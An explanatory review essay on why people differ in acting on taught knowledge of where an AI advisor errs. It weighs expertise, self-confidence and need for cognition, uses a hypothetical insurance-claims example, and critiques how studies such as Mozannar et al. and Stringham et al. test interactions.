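# Who acts on knowledge of an AI's errors: the roles of expertise, self-confidence and need for cognition

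## What does it mean to act on knowledge of an AI's errors, and how are differences between people measured?

People in many jobs get advice from AI systems on decisions such as whether to pay a claim, order a scan or buy a fund. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the mistakes often cluster in one describable kind of case, called an error region. A trainer can give users a taught error rule by describing this region in a sentence or showing examples. Some users then change how they treat the advice, and others do not. Three differences between people might explain why. Domain expertise is skill or professional experience in the task itself, not in using AI. Self-confidence is a person's estimate of the chance that their own answer is right. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, as measured by a questionnaire.

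In a hypothetical case, an insurer gives its claims handlers an AI system that marks each claim "pay" or "investigate". In training, the handlers learn that the system is wrong unusually often about water damage in rented flats, where it marks ordinary leaks as suspicious. A week later, two handlers, Marta and Owen, can both recite this rule. Each then receives a claim for a burst pipe in a rented flat. Both think the claim looks fine, but the system marks it "investigate". Marta pays it, while Owen opens an investigation, as he would have done before the training.

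### From knowing the rule to using it

Owen could have failed at any of several steps. He has to remember the rule while he is working, which is harder than repeating it when a trainer asks. He has to see that the rule applies to this claim, and real claims rarely make that obvious. He may have to decide, for example, whether a leak from the flat upstairs counts. Then he has to choose his own answer over the AI's, and a person can manage the first two steps but still defer to the AI.

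Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that draws a similar distinction. People must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect, and must also act on the difference. A quiz on the error rule tests neither, and it may also make the training look more effective than it is. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, warn against judging AI explanations by proxy tasks, in which participants predict an algorithm's output instead of making a decision with its help. They argue that proxy tasks push people to attend to the AI, and so probably make people look better than they are when they have their own decision to make. Reciting a rule about the AI seems to me to be a proxy task too.

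*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much behavior can vary among people who have understood the same thing. The experiment concerned AI advice in general, with no error rule. Some participants had an AI that advised on every financial decision, and others had one that sometimes withheld its advice. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about which kind of system they had. Among the remaining participants whose AI always advised, those who rated their own financial skill highest switched to its recommendation 38% of the time in the final two tasks, compared with 73% for the rest.

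### Reliance and the usual experiment

Reliance is what a person does with AI advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Someone can easily distrust a system and still follow its advice for lack of a better idea. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, as Owen did, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

In most experiments in this field, participants answer, see the advice, then answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this structure in 20 of the 22 experiments they examined. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, a participant read, for example, that they had \$5,000 to invest for three to five years and disliked extreme swings. They picked one of five options and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The AI's response then appeared on the screen as if it were being typed. Participants saw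 the scenario again with their first choice filled in, and kept or changed it. They were never told whether they were right.

Without the person's first answer, a researcher who sees a correct final answer cannot tell whether the person used the advice well or agreed with it from the start. The table shows the eight possible sequences and the two ways of scoring them that Raees and Papangelis found most often.

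| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Scored on the final answer | Scored on what the person did in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | wrongly followed the AI |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | rightly kept own answer |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | wrongly kept own answer |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | rightly followed the AI |
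| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

For a taught error rule, the first two rows matter most because they show whether people who had the right answer kept it when the advice was wrong. The third and fourth rows also matter, because a handler who hears that the system is bad at water damage may start to ignore its advice on fire damage. A test with only cases from the error region would miss that.

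When there are more than two options, a person can reject bad advice and still be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to find the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that was right three times in four. When the AI was wrong and showed its suggestion with an explanation, participants went along with it 64% of the time, chose some other wrong ingredient 27% of the time, and found the right one 8% of the time. People working without any AI found it on 49% of the same questions. (This too is a result about advice in general. Nobody had taught the participants where the AI failed.)

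One weakness of this design is that it can detect over-reliance only when the advice is wrong, and experimenters include few such cases. This limits everything discussed later. Participants in the meal study saw three wrong recommendations in each condition, which is enough to compare large groups but reveals little about any one person. In the financial study every recommendation was sound, so it could not measure over-reliance at all.

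The other weakness is that answering first changes behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues classify it as a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they accept advice, and tested it as a way to reduce over-reliance. A standard laboratory study therefore gives all its participants a mild form of an intervention that most office software does not include. If the intervention affects some people more than others, the differences between people in the laboratory will not quite match those at work.

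### Measuring the three traits

Researchers measure expertise by years of practice, accuracy on a test, or self-rating, and these measures can disagree. Self-rating measures perceived expertise, which is how expert people believe they are. Wolczynski and colleagues averaged three ratings, among them "I am able to recognize a good financial investment", and labelled the top 30% of scorers experts, but noted that the label implied no credentials. On the first two tasks, before the two versions of the AI diverged, these self-rated experts put their confidence at about 75 out of 100, against 56 for everyone else. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate, at 79% right against 74%, so findings about "experts" in this study are mostly about people who feel sure of themselves.

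Few studies in this literature involve professionals. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants in 20 of their 22 studies as novices. But any experiment in which participants answer, receive advice and answer again provides a tested measure of skill without extra testing, because researchers can use the accuracy of the first answers. This measure is rough when there are only eight or ten tasks.

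Self-confidence can be measured with a rating for each decision or one overall judgement. The financial study collected both. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before each piece of advice, and at the end they rated their agreement with "I have great confidence in the overall accuracy of my answers" on a five-point scale. Only ratings for each decision can show whether people feel surer when they are right. Owen needs that kind of confidence, because being confident in general will not help him if he doubts himself about burst pipes. An overall rating taken at the end also comes after people have seen the AI agree or disagree with them several times.

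Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the confidence scale is read as a percentage chance of being right, the figures above suggest that participants who did not see themselves as experts were underconfident on average.

Cacioppo and Petty (1982) introduced the questionnaire for need for cognition in *The need for cognition*. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) reports that Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated university faculty from assembly-line workers. Respondents rate how characteristic of them each statement is on a five-point scale. One statement is "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Others, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", indicate a low need for cognition, so the scorer reverses their ratings. An 18-item version from 1984 correlated at .95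 with the 34-item one.

Experiments on AI advice are usually too short to include all 18 items of the need for cognition scale. Buçinca and colleagues used four items, and Wolczynski and colleagues used three, only for exploratory purposes. Coelho and colleagues validated a six-item form on 1,596 people because researchers kept making up short forms that nobody had checked. They describe a two-item form that missed an effect longer versions reliably detected, and a replication project whose shortened scale failed to reproduce a classic result that the 18-item scale did reproduce. Noise in the scale puts some people in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

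The traits also overlap. In the meal study, participants above the median in need for cognition chose the best replacement ingredient 44% of the time with AI help, compared with 23% for those below it. If the higher group gains more from an intervention, the cause could be that they enjoy thinking or that they are better at the task, and the questionnaire alone cannot show which.

### What shows that a trait makes a difference

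A moderator is a trait that changes the size or direction of an intervention's effect. For example, expertise would moderate the effect of error-rule training if the training reduced over-reliance by a different amount in experts than in novices. Experts might also over-rely less than novices before any training, but that alone would not make expertise a moderator.

The evidence for a moderator is an interaction test: work out the effect in each group, subtract one from the other, and ask whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Wolczynski and colleagues did this. An AI that sometimes withheld advice raised later acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among the rest. The interaction is the gap between those two effects, about 20 points, and their test of it gave p = 0.027. (The p-value is the probability of a gap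 at least this large if the two groups really responded alike. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.)

To show that an effect differs between two groups, researchers need to test the difference itself. Some instead test each group separately and report that the effect was significant in one and not in the other. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles and found 157 in which the researchers had reason to compare two effects. The researchers tested the difference in 78 of these and made this mistake in the other 79.

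The shortcut fails because similar effects can have very different significance levels. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). A result with p = 0.005 is usually taken as strong evidence, and one with p = 0.2 as weak evidence. The first is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.3, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, well below the 1.96 needed for significance.

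In the meal study, Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median of need for cognition and tested each half separately. Cognitive forcing designs cut over-reliance significantly in the upper half, from 77% to 57%, but the drop in the lower half, from 50% to 37%, was not significant. The researchers concluded that the designs helped the upper half more. The results lean that way, but the evidence is weak. The drops of 20 and 13 points differ by 7 points, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the four averages as independent, gives that difference a standard error of about 11. The share of fully correct choices rose by 9 points in the upper half and 3 in the lower, a difference of 6 points with a standard error of about 4.

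### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose half of N participants receive training, half of each group are experts, and individual scores have standard deviation σ. The average effect of training is the difference between two means of N/2 people each, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. The interaction, which is the difference between training's effect on experts and its effect on non-experts, involves four means of N/4 people each. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, twice as large.

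How many more people that requires depends on how big the interaction is. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works through three cases with the same average effect. Read the effects as percentage points off the over-reliance rate:

| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
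|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |

In the top row, the interaction is half the size of the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so making up this factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many participants. The studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis averaged 309 participants. If that were just enough to detect the average effect, detecting the interaction in the top row would take about 4,900.

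The figure of 16 is debatable because it assumes that interactions tend to be half the size of average effects, which Gelman calls a reasonable baseline and one of his commenters calls contentious. A taught error rule that experts use and novices ignore altogether would belong in the bottom row, where detecting the interaction takes no larger a sample than detecting the average effect. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, starts from the effect in a single group instead. If a moderator shrinks that effect by 70%, an experiment that needed 100 people to find the effect needs 800 to show the shrinkage.

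Studies that ignore this arithmetic mislead whether or not they find an interaction. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real average effect, the usual target, has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, so a null result is almost no evidence about whether people differ. When such a study does find a significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only overestimates reach significance. Small samples are normal throughout psychology. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* covers 159 recent studies from influential journals, whose median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%.

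Larger samples are one way to increase power. According to the same article, a mixed design, in which each person goes through more than one condition, increases power by 75% without adding participants. For error-rule training, that would mean recording how Marta and Owen handle burst pipes both before and after the training.

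## Why might the same error rule change one person's decisions and not another's?

Marta and Owen could both recite the rule about water damage in rented flats, but only Marta acted on it. They may have remembered and understood it equally well but differed in how much they trusted their own judgment. A person who receives advice can compare how likely the AI is to be right about this kind of case with how likely they are to be right themselves, and follow the AI if its chance looks higher. Teaching an error rule lowers the first estimate for cases in the error region but doesn't change the second. Suppose Owen now believes that the system gets 40% of these claims right. If he thinks he would get only 30% right himself, he can believe the rule and still follow the system's advice to open an investigation.

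### From pasteurization plants to AI advice

The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where John Lee and Neville Moray set it out in a 1994 article. Lee's 1992 dissertation of the same title, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could leave its controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined these ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers.

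Because of the bias term, two operators with the same ratings could still divide the work differently. Lee found that the operators' biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

Trust alone explains much less. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found an overall correlation of only .13 between trust in automation and its use across earlier studies. In her own experiments, on managing a simulated warehouse and spotting hostile ships, people used the automation more the further their trust exceeded their self-confidence. She also cites a 1995 study that found no correlation between people's accuracy without help and how much they used automation. That is expected if people compare beliefs, since they choose by the accuracy they think they have.

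Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, write the rule for AI advice as a threshold τ, where a person with self-confidence c keeps their own answer if c ≥ τ and takes the AI's answer otherwise. If τ is how accurate the person believes the AI is on that kind of case, they are comparing their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the AI. Teaching them an error rule then gives τ two values, a low one inside the error region and a higher one outside it.

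None of these researchers taught participants where a machine tends to fail. Lee's operators learned about faults by experiencing them, and a fault affected their trust over several trials. Using the comparison to explain what people do with a taught error rule goes beyond what these studies tested.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer's system now recommends one of five outcomes for each claim, from full payment to refusal. (With only two outcomes, a handler who expected to be right 30% of the time could do better by reversing their own answers.) The system is right on 90% of ordinary claims and 40% of claims in the error region. One claim in five falls in that region, so anyone who always follows the system is right on 80% of claims (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%).

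Four handlers learn both figures and remember them. To keep the sums simple, each is equally accurate inside and outside the region.

| Handler | Really right | Believes | What they do | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident expert | 75% | 95% | always decides alone | 75% | 87% |
| Underconfident novice | 50% | 30% | always follows the AI | 80% | 82% |
| Well-calibrated novice who checks for the region half the time | 50% | 50% | overrides the AI on half the claims in the region | 81% | 82% |
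| Well-calibrated weak novice | 30% | 30% | always follows the AI | 80% | 80% |

Handlers get the best possible score by following whichever is actually more accurate on each kind of claim, themselves or the AI. For the expert, that score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%.

The expert already ignores the system's advice in the error region, where her own judgement is better. Her whole loss of 12 points comes from ordinary claims, where the system beats her by 15 points but she still overrules it. A test made up only of water-damage claims would miss this loss. Teaching her more about the system's failures cannot help. She needs to find out how often she is wrong, for instance from a record that compares her answers on past claims with the system's.

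The underconfident novice loses 2 points, all of them inside the region. He believes the trainer that the system is poor at water damage, but he thinks he is worse. Evidence that he gets half of these claims right might change his decisions, but repeating the rule will not. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes overconfident people who dismiss correct recommendations and underconfident people who accept wrong ones. In its data, poor calibration was associated with both kinds of mistake.

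The half-checking novice already knows how accurate she and the system are, but she doesn't always notice when a claim is for water damage in a rented flat. When she notices, she overrides the system and is right 50% of the time, and when she doesn't, she follows it and is right 40% of the time. An on-screen label marking these claims would recover the point of accuracy she loses. It would not help the expert or the underconfident novice, who both already know what kind of claim they are judging.

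The weak novice does better by following the system in the error region, even though he knows it is weak there, so his reliance on it isn't a failure of training. In that region the system is right 40% of the time and he is right 30% of the time. If a trainer persuaded him to rely on his own judgement there, his overall score would fall from 80% to 78%. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, raise this problem with designs that encourage people to doubt an AI whenever its own confidence is low. They propose estimating how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on each case, and steering the person towards whichever is more likely to be right.

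Three of these four handlers would have investigated the burst pipe, as Owen did. He may have underestimated his own accuracy, failed to notice that the claim fell in the region, or judged correctly that the system was still more likely to be right than he was. An observer who sees only that he followed bad advice will count each case as over-reliance. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know how confident he was in his own answer, how accurate he is on such claims, and whether he noticed that this claim fell in the region.

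### How far off can a person's self-confidence be?

People can badly misjudge their own accuracy without making worse decisions. An expert who is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 88% will still follow the AI on ordinary claims and overrule it in the region where it is less accurate. The misjudgment harms decisions only when one of the AI's two accuracy figures, for ordinary claims or for that region, falls between the person's actual accuracy and their estimate of it.

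Suppose that before the training, everyone thinks the system is 80% accurate on any claim, which is its true average. The next table shows what the training changes for handlers who are all correct 75% of the time but differ in self-confidence.

| Believed own accuracy | Before training | After training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 40% | always follows | always follows | 80% | 80% |
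| 40% to 80% | always follows | overrides the AI only in the region | 80% | 87% |
| 80% to 90% | always decides alone | overrides the AI only in the region | 75% | 87% |
| above 90% | always decides alone | always decides alone | 75% | 75% |

Handlers whose self-confidence is between 80% and 90% gain the most, entirely because they learn to follow the AI more. This happens only if the trainer also tells them that the AI is right on 90% of other claims. A handler who hears only about the failures, and still thinks the AI is right on 80% of other claims, has no reason to start accepting its advice.

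All this assumes that people confine their doubts to the region. Lee and See's 2004 review of research on automation, *Trust in automation*, calls this functional specificity: a person's trust reflects what particular parts of a system can do, rather than the system as a whole. Someone whose trust lacks this specificity might respond to a lesson about water damage by lowering her estimate of the system's accuracy to 70% on everything. If she correctly puts her own accuracy at 75%, she will stop following the system altogether, and the training will have lowered her score from 80% to 75%.

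### Is skipping the check a habit or a choice?

The half-checking novice knows the rule, trusts her own judgement the right amount and still misses half the cases. The usual psychological explanation is dual-process theory, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) traces to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In this theory, people think in two ways. One is fast, automatic and intuitive, and relies on rules of thumb. The other is slow, deliberate and effortful, and can overrule the first.

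On this account, people who use an AI that is right four times in five would learn to accept its recommendations, and soon do so without thinking. Using an error rule takes thought, from remembering it to choosing one's own answer over the AI's. If users accept a recommendation out of habit before they start that thinking, nothing prompts them to begin. People who enjoy effortful thinking should therefore use a taught rule more often, because they start thinking without a prompt. Cognitive forcing is based on the same reasoning, but supplies the prompt from outside.

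Vasconcelos and colleagues object that over-reliance is not an inevitable result of how minds work, because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit and follow the AI when checking is not worth it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes. It did on harder ones, where reading the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow and when they paid more for correct answers. The experiments tested reliance on AI advice in general, using a single artificial task, and the participants had learned nothing about where the AI tended to fail.

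The worked example gives the objection some support. If the half-checking novice checked every claim, she would get one more right in every hundred, and only two more than if she never checked. If each check takes a minute, a sensible person might well skip some. An expert who is right 75% of the time and knows it would get seven more right in every hundred by checking. So on the cost-benefit account, skilled people have more reason to use an error rule, regardless of how much they enjoy thinking.

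The maze results do not disprove dual-process theory. Its supporters can reply that higher pay is one of the things that prompt slow thinking, and Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that deliberate thought can override intuition. The two accounts disagree about whether a person who skips the check has in some sense decided to. Asking her may not settle this, because the researchers allow that the weighing behind such a decision can be subconscious. On both accounts, a label on water-damage claims should help, because it prompts the handler to check and makes the check almost effortless. The accounts differ more over an accuracy bonus that handlers learn about once and then forget. Such a bonus leaves the habit in place, so a strict dual-process account gives little reason to expect it to work for long.

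### What evidence could refute the model?

The strict version of the belief-comparison explanation already has problems. Takayanagi and colleagues had 121 people read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. Participants answered on a slider, whose distance from the middle showed their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80%, assigned at random. The figures below are the share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's prediction.

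| Confidence in own first answer | AI stated to be 51% accurate | AI stated to be 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| above the median | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| below the median | 39.8% | 44.9% |

As expected, people followed the AI more when they were less sure of themselves and, on average, when its stated accuracy was higher. But someone who is close to guessing should nearly always take the advice of an AI that is right 80% of the time, and people with low confidence took it less than half the time. The confidence slider did not ask for a probability, so some of them may have thought they were more than 80% likely to be right, but it is unlikely that more than half did. More probably, people give their own answer extra weight simply because it is theirs, or do not believe the AI's stated accuracy.

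The higher accuracy figure had a significant effect on confident people but not on the others. However, the researchers tested the two groups separately, so this does not show that the groups responded differently.

The switch from following to refusing also looks gradual. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants disagreed with an AI's answer in 206 trials. They adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels and 35.9% of the time at the highest. If each person had a strict threshold, their own rate would drop suddenly, but averaging over people with different thresholds could still produce a gradual decline. With about eight trials per person, the data can't show whether individuals switched suddenly or gradually. They still fit a looser version of the model, in which a wider gap between the two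 beliefs makes following more likely.

People's confidence in the AI and their confidence in themselves may not change separately. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a staff retreat, and gave some of them, chosen at random, a plan written by a language model. Seeing the plan raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Neither result concerns taught error rules, but both cast doubt on the assumption that training changes only what people believe about the AI. Owen might hear that the system often makes mistakes on water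 damage claims and conclude that such claims are hard for everyone. He would then lose confidence in himself as well as in the system, and go on following it.

An experiment on error-rule training could contradict even the looser model, which makes three predictions. First, people with middling self-confidence should change most, and those at either extreme least. If very confident people changed as much as the rest, the model would be wrong about what stops people from using the rule. A straight line fitted to confidence and the effect of training could miss this pattern, because the line can be flat even when the effect peaks in the middle. Second, experts and novices with equal self-confidence should be equally likely to use the rule, although the experts would benefit more from it. If they were not equally likely, something besides the two beliefs would be affecting their decisions, as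 Lee's individual biases already suggest. Third, a label on claims in the region should help people who forget to check but have no effect on overconfident experts.

Such an experiment has to measure both beliefs before participants see the advice, separately for cases inside and outside the error region. Otherwise, when someone ignores the rule, a researcher can always make the model fit by supposing that the person was too sure of themselves or not sure enough.

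## Who gains from being taught where an AI errs?

Researchers who teach people where an AI errs have mostly studied whether the teaching works, and have said much less about who benefits. Their experiments still offer some evidence on that question, because people given the same lessons often learn different rules, or learn the same rule and apply it differently.

### Half the learners drew the right lesson

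Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, asked crowd workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, participants could submit their own answer or press a button to submit an AI's answer without seeing it. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly where it failed. They sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest. Pressing the button on a topic the AI always got wrong was therefore over-reliance.

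Fifty people went through nine practice questions, each from a different topic. After each question, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two more passages, one just inside the region and one just outside it. They then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. These rules stayed on the screen during the 15-question test.

The researchers read the rules without looking at the test scores and judged that 25 of the 50 participants had found the right topics. Another 14 wrote rules about the wrong feature, or rules that were too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" where the real topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Who learns also depends on the teaching method. In a second group of 50, who studied examples that an older method had picked and annotated, only 14 found the right topics.

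Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its words matched the correct answer. Participants with accurate rules averaged 62.8 on the test and those with inaccurate rules 53.5, a significant difference. A third group, who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, averaged 57.6. The lessons may have helped those who understood them, but the researchers did not control who did. People who worked out that the AI is weak on soccer may simply be better readers, who would answer more questions correctly with or without a lesson. Nobody in the experiment took a test without the AI, so there is no way to separate the two explanations with these data.

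The accurate half also did little better than pressing the button at random, even with the correct rule next to the passage. When they pressed it, the AI's answers scored 53.4 on average, compared with 50.0 for people whose rules were wrong and 46.7 for the AI over the whole test. Pressing only on topics the AI always got right would have given an average of about 100.

Low self-confidence does not easily explain this, because even a wild guess is at least as good as the AI's answer on a topic it always gets wrong. But participants had seen only one example from each topic, so they may have thought the AI was merely weak there. The researchers had also made the task harder by deleting a helpful sentence from each passage. A person who has no idea how to answer loses little by accepting the AI's answer, and saves the effort of reading.

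Before recruiting participants, the researchers tested their method on simulated learners who initially relied too much on an AI that was less accurate than they were. The table shows how far these learners' accuracy remained below the best possible.

| What the teacher knew when choosing 30 examples | Points short of the best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| where the learner is accurate, and when the learner already relies on the AI | 6.4 |
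| only where the learner is accurate | 6.9 |
| only when the learner already relies on the AI | 13.5 |
| (no lessons at all) | 16.7 |

In this simulation, the value of a lesson depends heavily on what the learner is already good at, which is a reason to expect domain expertise to matter. But the simulated learners follow the researchers' assumptions, so the table shows what the theory predicts and does not test it. The researchers chose the human participants' examples without knowing anyone's strengths, so a soccer fan and someone who had never watched a match practised on the same material.

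### Better results on traffic lights than on exam questions

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used software to write the descriptions, since half the learners had failed to describe the regions themselves. The software starts from a record of when people did and did not use an AI's answer, and looks for groups of similar cases in which they should have chosen differently. A language model then describes each group in a sentence, and revises it when the software finds cases that the sentence wrongly includes or leaves out.

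In each lesson, participants judged one case, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description of the group of cases it came from, with advice to use or ignore the AI for that group. In one task, they judged whether a blurred photograph taken from a car showed a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as sociology and statistics, with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo. Each condition had about 50 people.

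| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Cases on which people pressed "Use AI Answer", no lessons | 16.5% | 40.0% |
| Cases on which people pressed "Use AI Answer", after lessons | 25.5% | 40.6% |

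The lessons significantly raised accuracy on traffic lights, by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Participants pressed the AI's button more often after the lessons. This fits the idea that some people gain from such training because they learn where to trust the AI, as the moderately overconfident handlers did in the worked example.

It is less clear that the written rules caused the gain. One description covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with typical traffic conditions", which fits many photographs taken from a car. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different method, without seeing descriptions, and scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than no lessons, and the researchers took it as a sign that the rules added something beyond practice. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another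 do not show that the two groups differ. The gap between the two taught groups is 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 implied by the published standard errors.

Even the people without lessons were told something about the AI's errors, because every participant saw a card with its accuracy, both overall and for particular kinds of case. For traffic lights, the card gave 62% for photographs with one to four lights and 86% for photographs with none. These figures roughly show where the AI errs, but a participant can hardly use them, since anyone who knows how many lights are in the picture has already answered the question. The experiment therefore compares detailed lessons with a brief notice, and may understate what teaching does for someone who starts with no information.

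Mozannar and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the null result on the exam questions. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its one-sentence explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already alerted people to some of its mistakes. The first reason fits the comparison of beliefs. If the AI gets 60% right in a subject and a person gets 53%, a rule about the AI's weakness there gives the person no reason to overrule it.

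This could be indirect evidence that domain expertise determines who gains, because the lessons worked on the task where people matched the AI and failed on the task where they lagged far behind it. However, the two tasks also differed in the AI, the explanations and the number of lessons. The lessons' effects on the two tasks differ by 6.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1 by a rough calculation, so even that difference is at the edge of significance. The experiment also does not show whether participants who were good at, say, sociology gained more from the lessons than the others.

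The researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to use the AI, and some answers concerned self-confidence. A language model summarised the answers for the traffic-light task. Participants who had taken the lessons mostly said they used the AI when they were uncertain, for example because visibility was poor. Those without lessons said they relied mainly on their own judgement and turned to the AI when in doubt. Participants who had taken the lessons more often mentioned relying on the AI, or outside factors such as the type of road. If the summaries are accurate, doubt led people to the AI in both groups. The researchers did not report confidence ratings, so it is unclear whether the most confident participants ignored the lessons most.

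Mozannar and colleagues also tried showing the advice next to each case during the test. Cabrera, Perer and Hong had tested a similar display in *Improving human-AI collaboration with descriptions of AI behavior* (2023), but Mozannar and colleagues say that study used simulated AI models and invented descriptions of their behaviour. On the exam questions, people who saw the advice without having taken the lessons scored 69.8%, about 5 points below those who saw no advice (p = 0.10 after correction), and took about six seconds longer per question. This is discouraging for the on-screen label meant to help novices who only half-check. However, a label on water-damage claims would always be right, whereas this display depended on regions that the software had guessed.

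### Predicting the AI's errors without having to answer

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) considers three possible reasons why the lessons failed on the exam questions: the AI's errors might be too scattered to describe, the software might have described them badly, or final accuracy might be the wrong thing to measure.

To test the first, they defined two numbers for any group of questions. Coverage is the share of the AI's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the insurer's case, 200 of the 1,000 claims fall in the error region, where the system gets 120 wrong and 80 right. It gets another 80 wrong elsewhere, so the region's coverage is 120 of 200 errors, or 60%, and its error ratio is 120/80, or 1.5. A rule with low coverage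 prevents few mistakes, and a rule with a low error ratio discourages people from following advice that is usually right.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the AI was wrong in at least a third of its attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. People taught GPT-4o's weaknesses would have less to remember but would also benefit less.

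The evidence favored the second possibility. The researchers had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well automatically generated descriptions matched groups they already knew to be error-prone. For mathematics exam questions, the 2023 method scored 2.4, while showing GPT-4o the errors and asking what they had in common scored about 4.5. The people who took the 2023 lessons had probably learned an imprecise account of where the AI errs.

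The third possibility led to a new experiment. Twenty people marked each of 20 exam questions "use AI", "don't use AI" or uncertain, and gave a reason. They then took the 2023 lessons, including the descriptions, and marked the same questions again in a random order. They did not have to answer the questions themselves. Their score was how often they correctly predicted whether the AI was likely to fail.

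Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was 0.88 times the standard deviation of the gains (d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). On a scale from 0 to 1, participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained 0.20 on average, and those with it gained 0.11. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people less familiar with language models stand to benefit more.

The study was too small to support that suggestion, and the paper reports no test of the difference. The published figures allow a rough one. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain was about 0.155, so the standard deviation of the gains was about 0.155/0.88, or 0.18. The difference between two groups of ten then has a standard error of about 0.18 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.08. The observed difference of 0.09 is only about 1.1 times the standard error, and unequal groups would give much the same result.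 Detecting a true difference of 0.09 with 80% probability would take around 120 people.

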